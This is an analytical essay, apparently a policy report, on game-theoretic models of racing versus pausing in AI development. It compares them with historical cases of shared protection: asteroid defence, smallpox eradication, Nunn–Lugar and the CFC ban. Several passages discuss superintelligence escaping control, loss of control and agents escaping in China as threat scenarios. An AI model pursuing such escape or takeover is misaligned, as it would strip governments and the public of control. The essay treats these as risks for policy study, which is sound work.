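|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap: how far the leader is ahead | 0 at parity |
| W | Winner's advantage: how much worse a safe defeat is than a safe victory | 0 to 1 (winner takes all) |
| C | Cost of catastrophe, when a safe victory is worth 1 | Can be far above 1 |
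| σ | Uncertainty about building superintelligence | When low, the side ahead almost always wins |
| s | Safety level | 1 for a state that pauses, 0.85 for one that races |

In this model, the risk of catastrophe depends only on how safe the winner is. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states, but there is no such risk if a pausing state wins. When both states follow the same policy, the leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its capability lead and σ sets how much luck affects the outcome. If one state races while the other pauses, the capability gap shifts by 0.15 in favor of the racing state.

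A state should pause even though its rival races if

C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

Here Q is the state's chance of losing if both race, and B, which equals (1 − s)/σ, measures the speed gained by racing. The threshold rises with the harm from a rival's safe victory (sW), the speed given up (e^B − 1) and the chance of losing (Q). Dividing by 1 − s lowers the threshold when racing is more dangerous, because a pause then removes more risk. The final −1 is there because a state that pauses and wins can enjoy its victory without the 15% risk.

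This is Olson's condition applied to restraint. An actor that holds back loses some chance of winning and gains its stake multiplied by the reduction in risk. The next table shows the loss and the gain for a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with σ = 0.1.

| State deciding whether to pause | Chance of safe victory if it races | Chance if it pauses | Fall in the risk of catastrophe | C needed to justify pausing |
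|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either state, at parity | 42.5% | 18.2% | 2.7 points | 8.9 |
| Leader, with a gap of 0.2 | 74.9% | 62.2% | 9.3 points | 1.4 |
| Laggard, with a gap of 0.2 | 10.1% | 2.9% | 0.4 points | 16.4 |

When competitors are level, pausing lowers a competitor's chance of victory by about 24 percentage points but lowers the risk of catastrophe by only 2.7. A pause is therefore worthwhile only if catastrophe is at least about nine times as bad as victory is good. A leader has reason to pause even if catastrophe is much less bad than that, because it will probably win anyway and its own caution then removes the danger. The laggard's caution achieves little because it will probably lose whatever it does.

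These thresholds are low compared with the stakes calculated earlier. If American lives are worth $3,400 trillion and winning is worth $30 trillion more than losing, C is about 113. At parity, the United States would prefer to race only if that difference exceeded roughly $380 trillion, more than a tenth of the value of those lives. Losing the race is unlikely to cost that much in lost growth, but it might if it led to conquest.

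The two states' thresholds together produce four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call "worlds".

| Situation | What the states do | C at parity | C with a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Each pauses only if it expects the other to | 1.6 to 8.9 | Doesn't occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Doesn't occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
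| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

With a gap of 0.2, the laggard joins the pause once C passes 3.6, because it can count on the leader to pause and needn't fear being left behind. If the leader were racing, the laggard would pause only once C passed 16.4.

The argument is weakest in assuming that a pausing state can still win. Roussel and colleagues describe pausing as a temporary halt, yet they give a state that pauses at parity an 18% chance of beating one that races. That chance fits a slow, careful project better than a real halt. If the chance were 5%, C would have to be 50 to justify the pause, and if it were 1%, about 277. If it were zero, no value of C would be high enough, because the rival would win and the risk would be the same 15% as if both states raced. On the dollar figures above, pausing at parity makes sense for the United States only if it keeps at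 least a 2.4% chance of winning.

The model also assumes that danger and speed rise together. Raising the risk of racing from 15% to 30% therefore doubles the boost as well, and the parity threshold climbs from 8.9 to 21.3. If the boost stayed constant, the same increase in risk would lower the threshold to 3.1. Which figure is more realistic depends on the source of the danger. Skipping tests saves time, so more danger from skipped tests does mean more speed. But if the danger exists because nobody knows how to align the system, a higher risk estimate only strengthens the case for pausing.

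### How the size of the catastrophe can drop out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a much bleaker conclusion. Two players are each close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work people do. The first to deploy becomes the leader and the other the follower. Their expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

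Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the AI, S is the follower's share of it, and π is the probability that the AI is safe. D is what a catastrophe costs each player, and I is the leader's outlay. A player deploys when leading is worth more than following. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels. What remains is

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

and D doesn't appear in it. To see whether deployment is worthwhile in itself, Tan sets the leader's payoff to zero and gets a break-even value of (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which does depend on D. Suppose the outlay is 1, the winner takes everything and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe.

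| Cost of catastrophe, D | Value at which players deploy | Break-even value | Width of the region between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 251.25 | 250 |

Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region". If V is 10 and D is 100, a player that deploys expects 8 from the prize, loses 20 to the risk of catastrophe and pays 1, for a total of −13. If it leaves deployment to the rival, it expects −20. So it deploys, although both players would be better off if nobody did. A worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring anyone. (Tan's Proposition 3 subtracts the break-even value from the deployment threshold, which would make the width negative. The subtraction should go the other way round, and then the conclusion holds.)

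Under nuclear deterrence, a state that doesn't launch its missiles can hope to avoid war, so the harm war would do is a reason not to launch. But in Tan's race, a state that holds back still suffers the catastrophe if its rival's AI fails.

The probability of catastrophe still matters a little, because the leader enjoys the prize only if the AI is safe. But if the chance of safety fell from 80% to 10%, the deployment threshold would rise only from 1.25 to 10, so a player would accept a 90% chance of ruin for a prize worth slightly more than ten times its outlay. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not stop the race, because it would leave the prize intact.

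Sharing the prize works better. If the follower gets a quarter of the value, the threshold doubles to 2.5. If the follower gets about 49%, the threshold reaches 51.25, the value at which deployment benefits the two players together when D is 100. At half, neither player has any reason to go first. Tan also considers a financial penalty that only the deployer pays, which wouldn't cancel out. But the full penalty would be twice the cost of the catastrophe, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much.

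The cancellation applies to the decision to deploy, not to safety research. An alignment method that both players adopt raises π for both. Raising π from 80% to 81% is worth 1 to the follower when D is 100, and 10 when D is 1,000. So even a government convinced that it can't stop racing has reason to fund such research even if no one else does, and that reason gets stronger as D increases.

### The actor that thinks itself safer

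So far both players' systems have been equally safe. If a player believes that its own is safer, the catastrophe term no longer cancels. In a winner-takes-all race, the deployment threshold becomes

(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

where π_self and π_rival are the chances that each player's AI is safe, as this player sees them. Tan calls the term D(π_self − π_rival) the "saviour premium". With an outlay of 1 and D at 100, a player that thinks itself just one percentage point safer has a threshold of zero. It would deploy an AI that was worth nothing to it, merely to stop its rival from deploying first. If D is 1,000, a tenth of a point is enough.

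The stake now matters a great deal, but it gives the worried actor reason to go faster. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of several leading AI companies. The same reasoning can also favor holding back. A player that gives its own AI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 90% has a threshold of 13.75, and so has good reason to let the rival go first.

An actor that is safer than its rivals reduces the risk by winning, so racing can be a way of supplying the public good. But two rivals can't both be the safer one, and each has commercial and political reasons to believe that it is. If both believe it, both deploy earlier than they would have if they had thought they were equally safe. Losing that time for safety work could easily raise the risk by more than the one percentage point that seemed to justify the hurry.

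### Why the two models disagree

In Tan's model, a player that holds back prevents nothing, because its rival deploys anyway at the same level of risk. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses can still win, and that there is no catastrophe if it does. The conclusions follow from these assumptions about the rival. If the pausing state had no chance of winning, the risk would cancel out of its decision in Roussel and colleagues' model too.

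Tan's assumption suits a late stage of the race, when two rivals both have systems that are nearly ready. It suits much less well a leader with a long head start or a government deciding years in advance whether to begin a crash programme. Small changes to the assumption also make the size of the stake matter again. If one player's restraint gives its rival just enough extra time to raise the chance of safety from 80% to 81%, the restrained player's deployment threshold doubles to 2.5 when D is 100 and rises to 13.75 when D is 1,000.

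Both models also assume that the danger comes only from whoever builds the first system. As the earlier calculation with two developers showed, stopping achieves much more when each developer adds its own risk. Suppose the rival's AI has a separate 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if it arrives second. Deploying another AI with the same risk would raise the total from 20% to 36%. In Tan's example, the threshold would then be about 26.6 when D is 100 and 251.6 when D is 1,000, almost exactly the break-even values, so the catastrophe would deter deployment.

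*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a race model to risks that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. Whether one actor has reason to hold back alone therefore depends more on whether a second dangerous system adds to the risk than on how bad extinction would be.

### When both sides would rather wait

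Whether a rival will race may be uncertain. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. One country's expected payoffs are as follows.

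| | Other country goes slowly | Other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| It goes slowly | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| It accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

When the other country accelerates, c appears in both payoffs and cancels, just as D does in Tan's model. When the other country goes slowly, c appears only in the payoff from accelerating. Going slowly is then better if

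c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the right-hand side is 24. If the shared loss is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither accelerated. If the shared loss is 50, neither wants to accelerate as long as the other doesn't. But mutual racing is still stable, so mistrust could still lead them to race.

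However large c is, neither country will slow down alone if its rival accelerates. This follows from the assumption that one reckless country is enough to create the whole danger, which makes restraint a pure weakest-effort good. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the danger might be greater when both accelerate. In that case, slowing down alone would remove part of the danger, and c would not cancel out completely.

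They also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. Cooperation becomes harder as AGI gets closer. With a shared cost of 10, as in the example above, going slowly together must return about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. If the chance is 50%, it must return 14 more. An agreement would therefore be easier to reach early, although governments may not take the danger seriously until late.

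*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay published in 2026, gives a similar condition in terms of the probability of catastrophe. If winning is worth W and catastrophe costs D, a mutual pause is stable when that probability is above

W / (W + D)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, its probability needs to be above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The formula doesn't include the harm from losing the race because neither side loses while both pause.

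Fear of losing still affects how much each side must trust the other before pausing. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% and catastrophe is 20 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should pause when it thinks the other is at least 45% likely to do the same. If losing is ten times as bad as winning is good, that threshold rises to 82%, but it falls to 35% if catastrophe is 100 times as bad as winning is good. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) makes the same point about inspections, arguing that the more dangerous the race is, the less perfect verification has to be.

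### How large the prize is

The case for racing is strongest if defeat would be permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that being months behind on AGI "could mean being permanently left behind", and that any arms control agreement would be unstable because breaking out would be so tempting. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also quotes a 2026 post in which Hunter Ash contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. A country with an unused nuclear arsenal can still retaliate if attacked, but a country that has refrained from building AGI can't suddenly produce one after a rival has switched one on.

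Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose this view in *Against racing to AGI* but set out two further arguments for it. The first is that AGI that does what people want could bring enormous benefits, and a race would bring them sooner. The second is that alignment research may depend on having the most capable systems, both to study and to use as researchers. If so, a slowdown would gain little safety, and racing adds less danger than most of the models assume.

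Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that the new system would then have to arrive in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. But a rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. Secrecy wouldn't help much, because a rival could copy the project and keep pace if its spies got in, and might resort to force if they didn't.

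A sudden leap would also leave very little time to check whether the methods that controlled the previous system still worked. Whoever controlled a system stronger than the world's armies could overpower their own country's courts and legislature, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the prize for winning, W, can rise to 1 while the risk from racing stays at 15%. Katzke and Futerman argue that whatever makes the prize large also makes catastrophe more likely, which is a serious objection to any model that treats the two as separate numbers. If they are right, someone who cites total military dominance as the reason to race should use a higher estimate of the risk than someone who expects only a profitable lead.

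Even so, Katzke and Futerman concede that a state may have a selfish reason to build. In their example, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it expects a 20% chance that China will, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. Building is the safer choice if those two outcomes are equally bad, but it may not be if dominance is less bad. If China's system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control, not building means a 2% chance of loss of control and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. Leaving aside the benefits of winning, the United States should then build only if it considers dominance at least 44% as bad as loss of control.

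Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would bring dominance. A country with very advanced AI might overwhelm one that has only today's systems, but not one that is only slightly behind. A decisive advantage would probably require a long lead, and long leads are hard to keep. Followers can train on a leader's outputs, and governments can steal a model. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only the top level would reliably keep out the best-resourced states. A government that saw a rival gaining a large lead could also sabotage the rival's data centres.

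The main reply is that a short lead could grow very quickly once AI does most AI research. AI already does much of this research, so the possibility deserves more weight than it did in 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would make loss of control more likely, and that a government gains nothing from winning if it loses control of its AI. This risk reduces the value of the prize but doesn't eliminate it, since a government might expect to stay in control and be right.

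They summarise their case with rough scores. Mutual restraint scores 3 for each country, and they lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, so a country no longer gains by breaking a mutual pause. But if the rival races, racing still scores 1 and holding back scores 0. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because restraint makes the rival less likely to race, and they wrote in July 2025 that no race to AGI had yet begun. This position is harder to maintain now that American officials give China as their reason for not pausing.

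A country can also shrink the prize for winning the race by making defeat less damaging. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States become more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AI development takes. In Roussel and colleagues' model, halving the winner's advantage lowers the parity threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to 3.9. The country that builds this resilience keeps much of the benefit, so free-riding is less of an obstacle to resilience than to restraint. Resilience also leaves the rival with less to win and so less reason to race, unless the rival mistakes the preparations for an attempt to get ahead.

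## Cases of great powers paying to reduce a global threat

Great powers have sometimes paid for protection that they had to share with everyone. The United States searches for asteroids that could hit any country. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both helped eradicate smallpox. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure and dismantle many Soviet weapons. Governments will evidently pay for a shared good without waiting for everyone else, but in these cases the sums were small and the money often came late.

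### Searching for asteroids

A large enough asteroid impact would kill people in every country, and no government would gain from allowing one. The United States began with the largest asteroids. In 1998 its space agency, NASA, took on a ten-year goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, which could do damage worldwide. It reached the goal by about 2011.

In 2005 Congress set NASA the harder goal of finding 90% of the objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. One of these could destroy a city or a region, but not civilisation. NASA missed the deadline. It had found about 45% of them by April 2025, up from 24% in September 2014, according to an audit by its Office of Inspector General, *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). At that pace it would reach 90% in the late 2040s.

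NASA hopes to speed up the search with NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that can detect dark asteroids and ones that the Sun's glare hides from the ground. In 2021 NASA expected the telescope to cost no more than $1 billion and launch in 2026. The project then received less money than it needed. In fiscal year 2023, for example, it received $90 million, while NASA had projected that it would need $174.2 million. The revised plan put the cost at $1.6 billion and the launch no later than June 2028.

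The outlook has since improved. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* reported that NASA expected to launch the telescope in late 2027. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* puts the telescope's 2026 funding at $300 million, more than the $266.3 million the White House had requested. NASA (2026) announced in October that the sunshade was ready. The survey should take 10 to 12 years, so NASA will probably reach Congress's target between 2037 and 2040, at least 17 years late.

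Finding an asteroid helps only if someone can deflect it. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one and posed no danger to Earth. The mission, called DART, cost about $325 million and shortened the asteroid's 12-hour orbit by about half an hour. It was the first test of its kind, and hitting an asteroid with a spacecraft is still the only deflection method NASA has demonstrated.

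Other countries contribute much less to asteroid defense than the United States. NASA-funded surveys have discovered more than nine-tenths of known near-Earth asteroids, and NASA also supports the Minor Planet Center, which collects observations from around the world. About 30 countries have members in an international warning network, but NASA coordinates it. Europe has sent a spacecraft, Hera, to inspect the results of DART.

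The American lives that NEO Surveyor could save may not by themselves justify its $1.6 billion cost. At $10 million per life, the telescope would have to save 160 Americans on average. An object at least 140 metres across hits Earth roughly once in 20,000 years, and the United States covers about 2% of the planet's surface, so one should hit the country about once in a million years, a chance of one in 10,000 over a century. To save 160 American lives on average over that century, a warning would have to save 1.6 million people when such a strike occurred. Most strikes would hit thinly populated land and kill far fewer.

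Preventing property damage and tsunamis would add to the benefit, as would finding the few remaining asteroids large enough to harm Americans wherever they landed. Even so, Congress probably has other motives. In a poll that the Inspector General cites, six in ten Americans said monitoring dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA.

The American record fits Olson's theory fairly well. The United States has found nearly all the asteroids that would endanger its own citizens wherever they struck, but has been slow to find the smaller ones, about 98% of which would land somewhere else. Indifference to foreigners can't be the whole explanation, though, because Congress itself had set the target that NASA missed. The Inspector General blames unstable funding and weak management. Asteroid defence also competes for money with scientific missions, which many space scientists value more.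 In May 2025 one full-time civil servant, helped by one contractor, was overseeing the office responsible for asteroid defence.

### Eradicating smallpox

In 1967 smallpox infected 10 to 15 million people and killed 1.5 to 2 million of them, nearly all in poor countries. Rich countries had eliminated the disease at home but kept vaccinating in case travellers brought it back. A Soviet delegate had proposed worldwide eradication to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958, and in 1967 the WHO began an intensified campaign. The last natural outbreak was in October 1977.

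The smallpox eradication campaign was cheap. In *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the WHO's history of the campaign, Fenner, Henderson and colleagues (1988) put international spending from 1967 to 1979 at $98 million. The countries that still had smallpox spent about $200 million more. According to another chapter, *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, the United States gave $25.0 million, Sweden $15.7 million and the Soviet Union $8.8 million. These figures exclude their dues to the WHO's regular budget, which supplied about a third of the international money.

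These figures understate the Soviet contribution. The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979, compared with more than 190 million from the United States. The accounts valued donated vaccine at an average of $17 per thousand doses, although it cost $30 to $40 to make in an industrialised country. At that cost, the Soviet doses were worth $42 million to $56 million. Some were donated before the intensified campaign, but the Soviet Union may well have given more than the United States.

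Both countries had selfish reasons to contribute. Protecting itself from smallpox cost the United States about $150 million in 1968, mostly for vaccinations and the working time lost to their side effects. Fenner and colleagues cite an estimate that, once these costs ended, the country saved as much as its total contribution to the campaign every 26 days. Their own figures imply that this took about two months, which is still a very high return.

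Barrett calculated in *Eradication versus control* (2004) that, at a discount rate of 3%, saving $150 million a year was worth about $5 billion to the United States, or 50 times the total cost of the international aid. The United States would have gained even if it had paid for everything, so it easily met Olson's condition.

The smallpox campaign nevertheless came close to running out of money. The WHO's members approved its initial budget by only two votes. In July 1975 the organisers had $345,000 of the $1.56 million in extra funds they expected to need for 1976. By February 1976 Ethiopia was the only country with known smallpox, and D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign, warned that he could not fund the work there beyond April or May. Sweden and other donors covered much of the shortfall over the years.

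Barrett suggests that the American government may have been reluctant because it hoped others would pay, or thought it unfair to pay for something that benefited everyone. He also suggests that the gains were spread so thinly among Americans that nobody had much reason to lobby for them. Another reason may be that the United States stopped routine vaccination in 1972, five years before the last outbreak, and so already had much of the saving. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007), he concludes that eradication was not inevitable, although theory suggests that free-riding should not have been a problem.

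Money from one rich country could not have finished the job without everyone else's cooperation. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication* (2003), explains why with a model from epidemiology. If one infected person would infect R₀ others in a population with no immunity, a country eliminates the disease when the immune share of its population reaches

1 − 1/R₀

In a population with no immunity, each polio case leads to about six new ones (R₀ ≈ 6). If more than five-sixths of people are immune, each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, and the disease dies out. Eradication requires every country to pass this threshold, so it depends on the country with the weakest effort.

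The last country to eliminate a disease would benefit the whole world but would count only its own gain. It also has less reason to vaccinate once its neighbours have succeeded, because it is less likely to import infections. Elimination may therefore not be worth the cost to that country, even when it is clearly worth it to the world. This problem hardly arose with smallpox. India gained about as much each year as the United States did, and its additional costs were only about $17 million in total. It had tried to eliminate the disease earlier and failed because it lacked the technical and managerial skill. Outside help worked because the countries that received it already wanted to eliminate smallpox.

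### Paying to disarm a rival

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would lose control of its nuclear weapons. Congress responded by letting the Defense Department spend up to $400 million to help secure, transport and destroy them. The programme became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction, or Nunn–Lugar, after Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, the senators who proposed it.

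The United States protected itself by funding the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) quotes William Perry, a former defence secretary, calling it "defense by other means". The programme destroyed missiles that could have hit American cities and made it harder for terrorists to buy or steal a bomb. By 2013 the United States was spending about $1.65 billion a year on this kind of work across several agencies and many countries. At $10 million per life, a bomb that killed 100,000 Americans would cost $1 trillion, so a year's spending paid for itself if it lowered the chance of such an attack by one in 600.

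The United States spent more than $10 billion in total over two decades. Other rich countries helped too, especially after 2002, when the G8 group of large economies agreed to raise up to $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States. By the Defense Department's final count in 2013, the programme had deactivated more than 7,600 strategic nuclear warheads and destroyed more than 900 intercontinental missiles. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all the nuclear weapons they had inherited. American money also helped Russia build a plant for destroying chemical weapons.

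Some of this would have happened anyway, since Russia had old missiles to retire and treaties to comply with. Dvorkin (2015) recalls that, during George W. Bush's first term, Republicans objected that Russia was modernising its nuclear forces and could afford to dispose of its old weapons itself. Congress cut the programme's funding in 2002 but later restored it. The objection had some force, because American spending on Russia's old missiles could free Russian money for new ones. But stopping would have put Americans in danger too, so the threat to stop was not very credible.

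Russia ended the arrangement. In June 2013 it let the main agreement with the U.S. Defense Department expire, though some cooperation on nuclear security continued. Relations then broke down over Ukraine. According to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015), Russian officials told American officials in December 2014 that Russia's state nuclear company would no longer accept American help with security at a number of sites. The United States was still willing to pay, but it couldn't guard Russian uranium and plutonium without Russia's permission.

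The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, argues that the programme was possible only because Russia needed help and the United States was generous to a "battered rival". This seems right. In the 1990s Russia could barely pay its soldiers and nuclear scientists. As it recovered, it needed the money less and became less willing to tolerate American inspectors at its most secret sites.

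### How the cases compare with AI

The table compares the American contributions. The shares of GDP are approximate.

| | American spending | Share of GDP per year | Role of a rival | Advantage given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid search | $300 million for NEO Surveyor in 2026 | 0.001% | None | None |
| Smallpox | $25 million over 13 years | 0.0002% | The Soviet Union proposed the campaign and gave vaccine | None |
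| Nunn–Lugar and related programmes | $1.65 billion in 2013 | 0.01% | Russia had to admit American staff | None |

A $10 billion programme of AI safety research, spread over ten years, would cost about 0.003% of GDP a year. There are precedents for an effort of that size, since this is more than the United States spends on the asteroid telescope and less than it spent on threat reduction. None of these cases is a precedent for a $0.3 trillion programme, which would cost ten times as large a share of GDP as threat reduction did, even spread over ten years. The calculation that such a programme would pay for itself may be correct, but that might not persuade the American government to fund it, since it spent less than $100 million on smallpox when the return was 50 to one.

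The usefulness of AI safety research also depends more on other people's choices than that of the search for asteroids does. Once NASA has calculated an asteroid's orbit, every country can use the result, but rival AI developers may decline to adopt an alignment method.

The smallpox campaign is a better guide to spreading such methods. It suggests that, even during a bitter rivalry, a rich country can raise the weakest effort by paying for it if the weakest participants want to succeed but lack money or skill. Small AI developers that can't afford good testing or security may be in that position. A leading Chinese company has the skill, and if it skips a precaution to win, free testing tools won't change that decision.

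The nearest AI equivalent of Nunn–Lugar would be for the United States to help Chinese developers contain their agents or protect their models from theft. It might have good reason to pay for this, since an agent that escaped in China could attack American systems. But unlike Russia in the 1990s, China has little need of American money and would be suspicious of American engineers in its laboratories. The help could also strengthen China in the AI race, because some safety techniques make AI more capable. Destroying Russia's missiles carried less of this danger, although the Republicans who complained about Russian modernisation had a milder version of the same worry.

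The United States did not give up anything it wanted to keep in any of these cases. Destroying Russian missiles improved its military position, and ending vaccination saved it money. The cases are therefore evidence only about safety spending. A government that readily pays for telescopes and vaccines might still refuse the much larger sacrifice of pausing AI development.

### Whether these cases are typical

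All three efforts are well known partly because they achieved something, so we can't infer from them how often great powers pay for shared protection. Barrett notes that earlier campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria all failed. The malaria failure also made smallpox harder to defeat, because it led UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, to decide against supporting another eradication attempt. Even after Covid-19, the United States has continued to spend far less on preventing pandemics than prevention would be worth to the country.

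This bias makes acting alone look easier than it usually is, but it doesn't explain the shortfalls, which occurred even in cases chosen for their success. The smallpox campaign nearly ran out of money when only one country still had the disease, so a less attractive investment will probably have more trouble getting funded.

The economics of eradicating polio resembled those of smallpox, but the outcome was different. In 2004 Barrett reported that eradication would save the United States about $230 million a year, worth roughly $7.6 billion in total, if vaccination could stop. The campaign was then $130 million short of what it needed for the next two years. It had expected to eliminate the wild virus by about 2005, but in 2025 the virus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan. By then money was not the only obstacle, because armed groups had kept vaccinators out of parts of both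 countries and foreign donors could not simply pay for access.

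## Cases of one great power holding back alone

Slowing AI development would mean giving up something useful, which no country had to do to find asteroids or eradicate smallpox. The United States has accepted such restraint at least twice without waiting for its rivals, though it gave up little that it valued either time. It renounced biological weapons in 1969 and banned most of the aerosol sprays that damaged the ozone layer in 1978.

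### The aerosol ban

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and, above all, spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light, a cause of skin cancer. As with greenhouse gases, each country's cuts add to everyone else's. The United States used nearly half of the world's CFCs.

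According to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), American consumers quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFC propellants in all but essential uses, and American production of aerosols with CFCs fell by nearly 95%. The ban didn't cover refrigerators and air conditioners, which people would have missed far more.

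Hydrocarbons were a cheap alternative to CFCs in most spray cans. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put the price of CFCs at $2.25 a kilogram and that of hydrocarbons at $0.65, plus about ten cents for handling a flammable gas. Prices may have been different in 1978, but Sunstein also describes the ban as costing little.

Europe did not follow the United States in banning CFC aerosols. The European Community thought the science too speculative to justify the expense, and Britain earned a good deal from exporting CFCs. Europe then overtook the United States as the main source of emissions. Although the ban was cheap, it lost some official support in the United States. In 1982 members of an American delegation said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. A year later the United States began asking other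 countries to adopt the same ban, and their doing so would have cost Americans almost nothing more.

### What deeper cuts were worth to the United States

In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments began to negotiate seriously about cutting CFCs in all their uses. In the Reagan administration, the EPA wanted large cuts, but the White House budget office was sceptical.

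An economic analysis helped settle the argument. In *Ozone Background Paper*, a memo from the president's Council of Economic Advisers, Moore (1987) considered a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20% cut. The EPA expected this to prevent about 992,900 skin cancer deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075. Moore valued those lives at $1,328 billion, or about $1.3 million each after discounting, and put the cost of the policy at no more than $13 billion. The benefits would have covered that cost even if each life were valued at $14,000.

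Moore's figures assumed an international agreement. The EPA also estimated what the United States would gain if it alone made the Montreal Protocol's cuts. The September 1987 treaty required a 50% reduction in CFCs by 1998. Sunstein takes the results, which are in 1985 dollars, from Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*.

| | United States acts alone | All parties comply |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
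| Cost to the United States | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Net gain | $1,352 billion | $3,554 billion |
| Ozone loss by 2050 (15.7% without controls) | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 (50% without controls) | 49% | 1.2% |

Acting alone easily meets Olson's condition, since the benefit is 65 times the cost. The estimate is open to question because it relies on a projection of more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 and on a low discount rate, so it gives a lot of weight to Americans not yet born. But the United States would lose by acting alone only if a higher discount rate removed more than 98% of the benefit.

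Most of that benefit came from delaying ozone loss. American cuts would have prevented about a third of the loss expected by 2050, but almost none of the loss expected by 2100, because other countries' emissions would have kept growing. Delaying ozone loss saves lives because every year with a thicker ozone layer means fewer cancers. Delaying a dangerous AI system also postpones the danger, but it makes catastrophe less likely only if someone uses the time to make the system safer.

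### Why the United States still wanted a treaty

The Montreal Protocol added $2,202 billion to the American benefit at no extra cost. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, warned that manufacturing could move to countries that stayed out, a problem known as leakage. The treaty therefore included trade sanctions, which made it costly to stay out or cheat. Developing countries got more time to comply and, initially, $400 million in aid.

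American companies had their own reason to want other countries to restrict CFCs. By 1986 they had made good progress on substitutes, and a worldwide restriction would create a worldwide market for them. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans had already developed substitutes in secret. New technology eventually made the cuts cheaper than the EPA had expected.

It is hard to know whether the United States would have made the deeper cuts alone, because it was pressing for a treaty at the same time. Sunstein cites research by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler showing that many countries cut their emissions before the treaty took effect, and by more than it required, which suggests self-interest was enough. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* reaches the opposite conclusion by projecting how CFC production would have grown with national income if countries had kept acting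 separately. Europe's preference in 1987 for only a freeze supports the second view.

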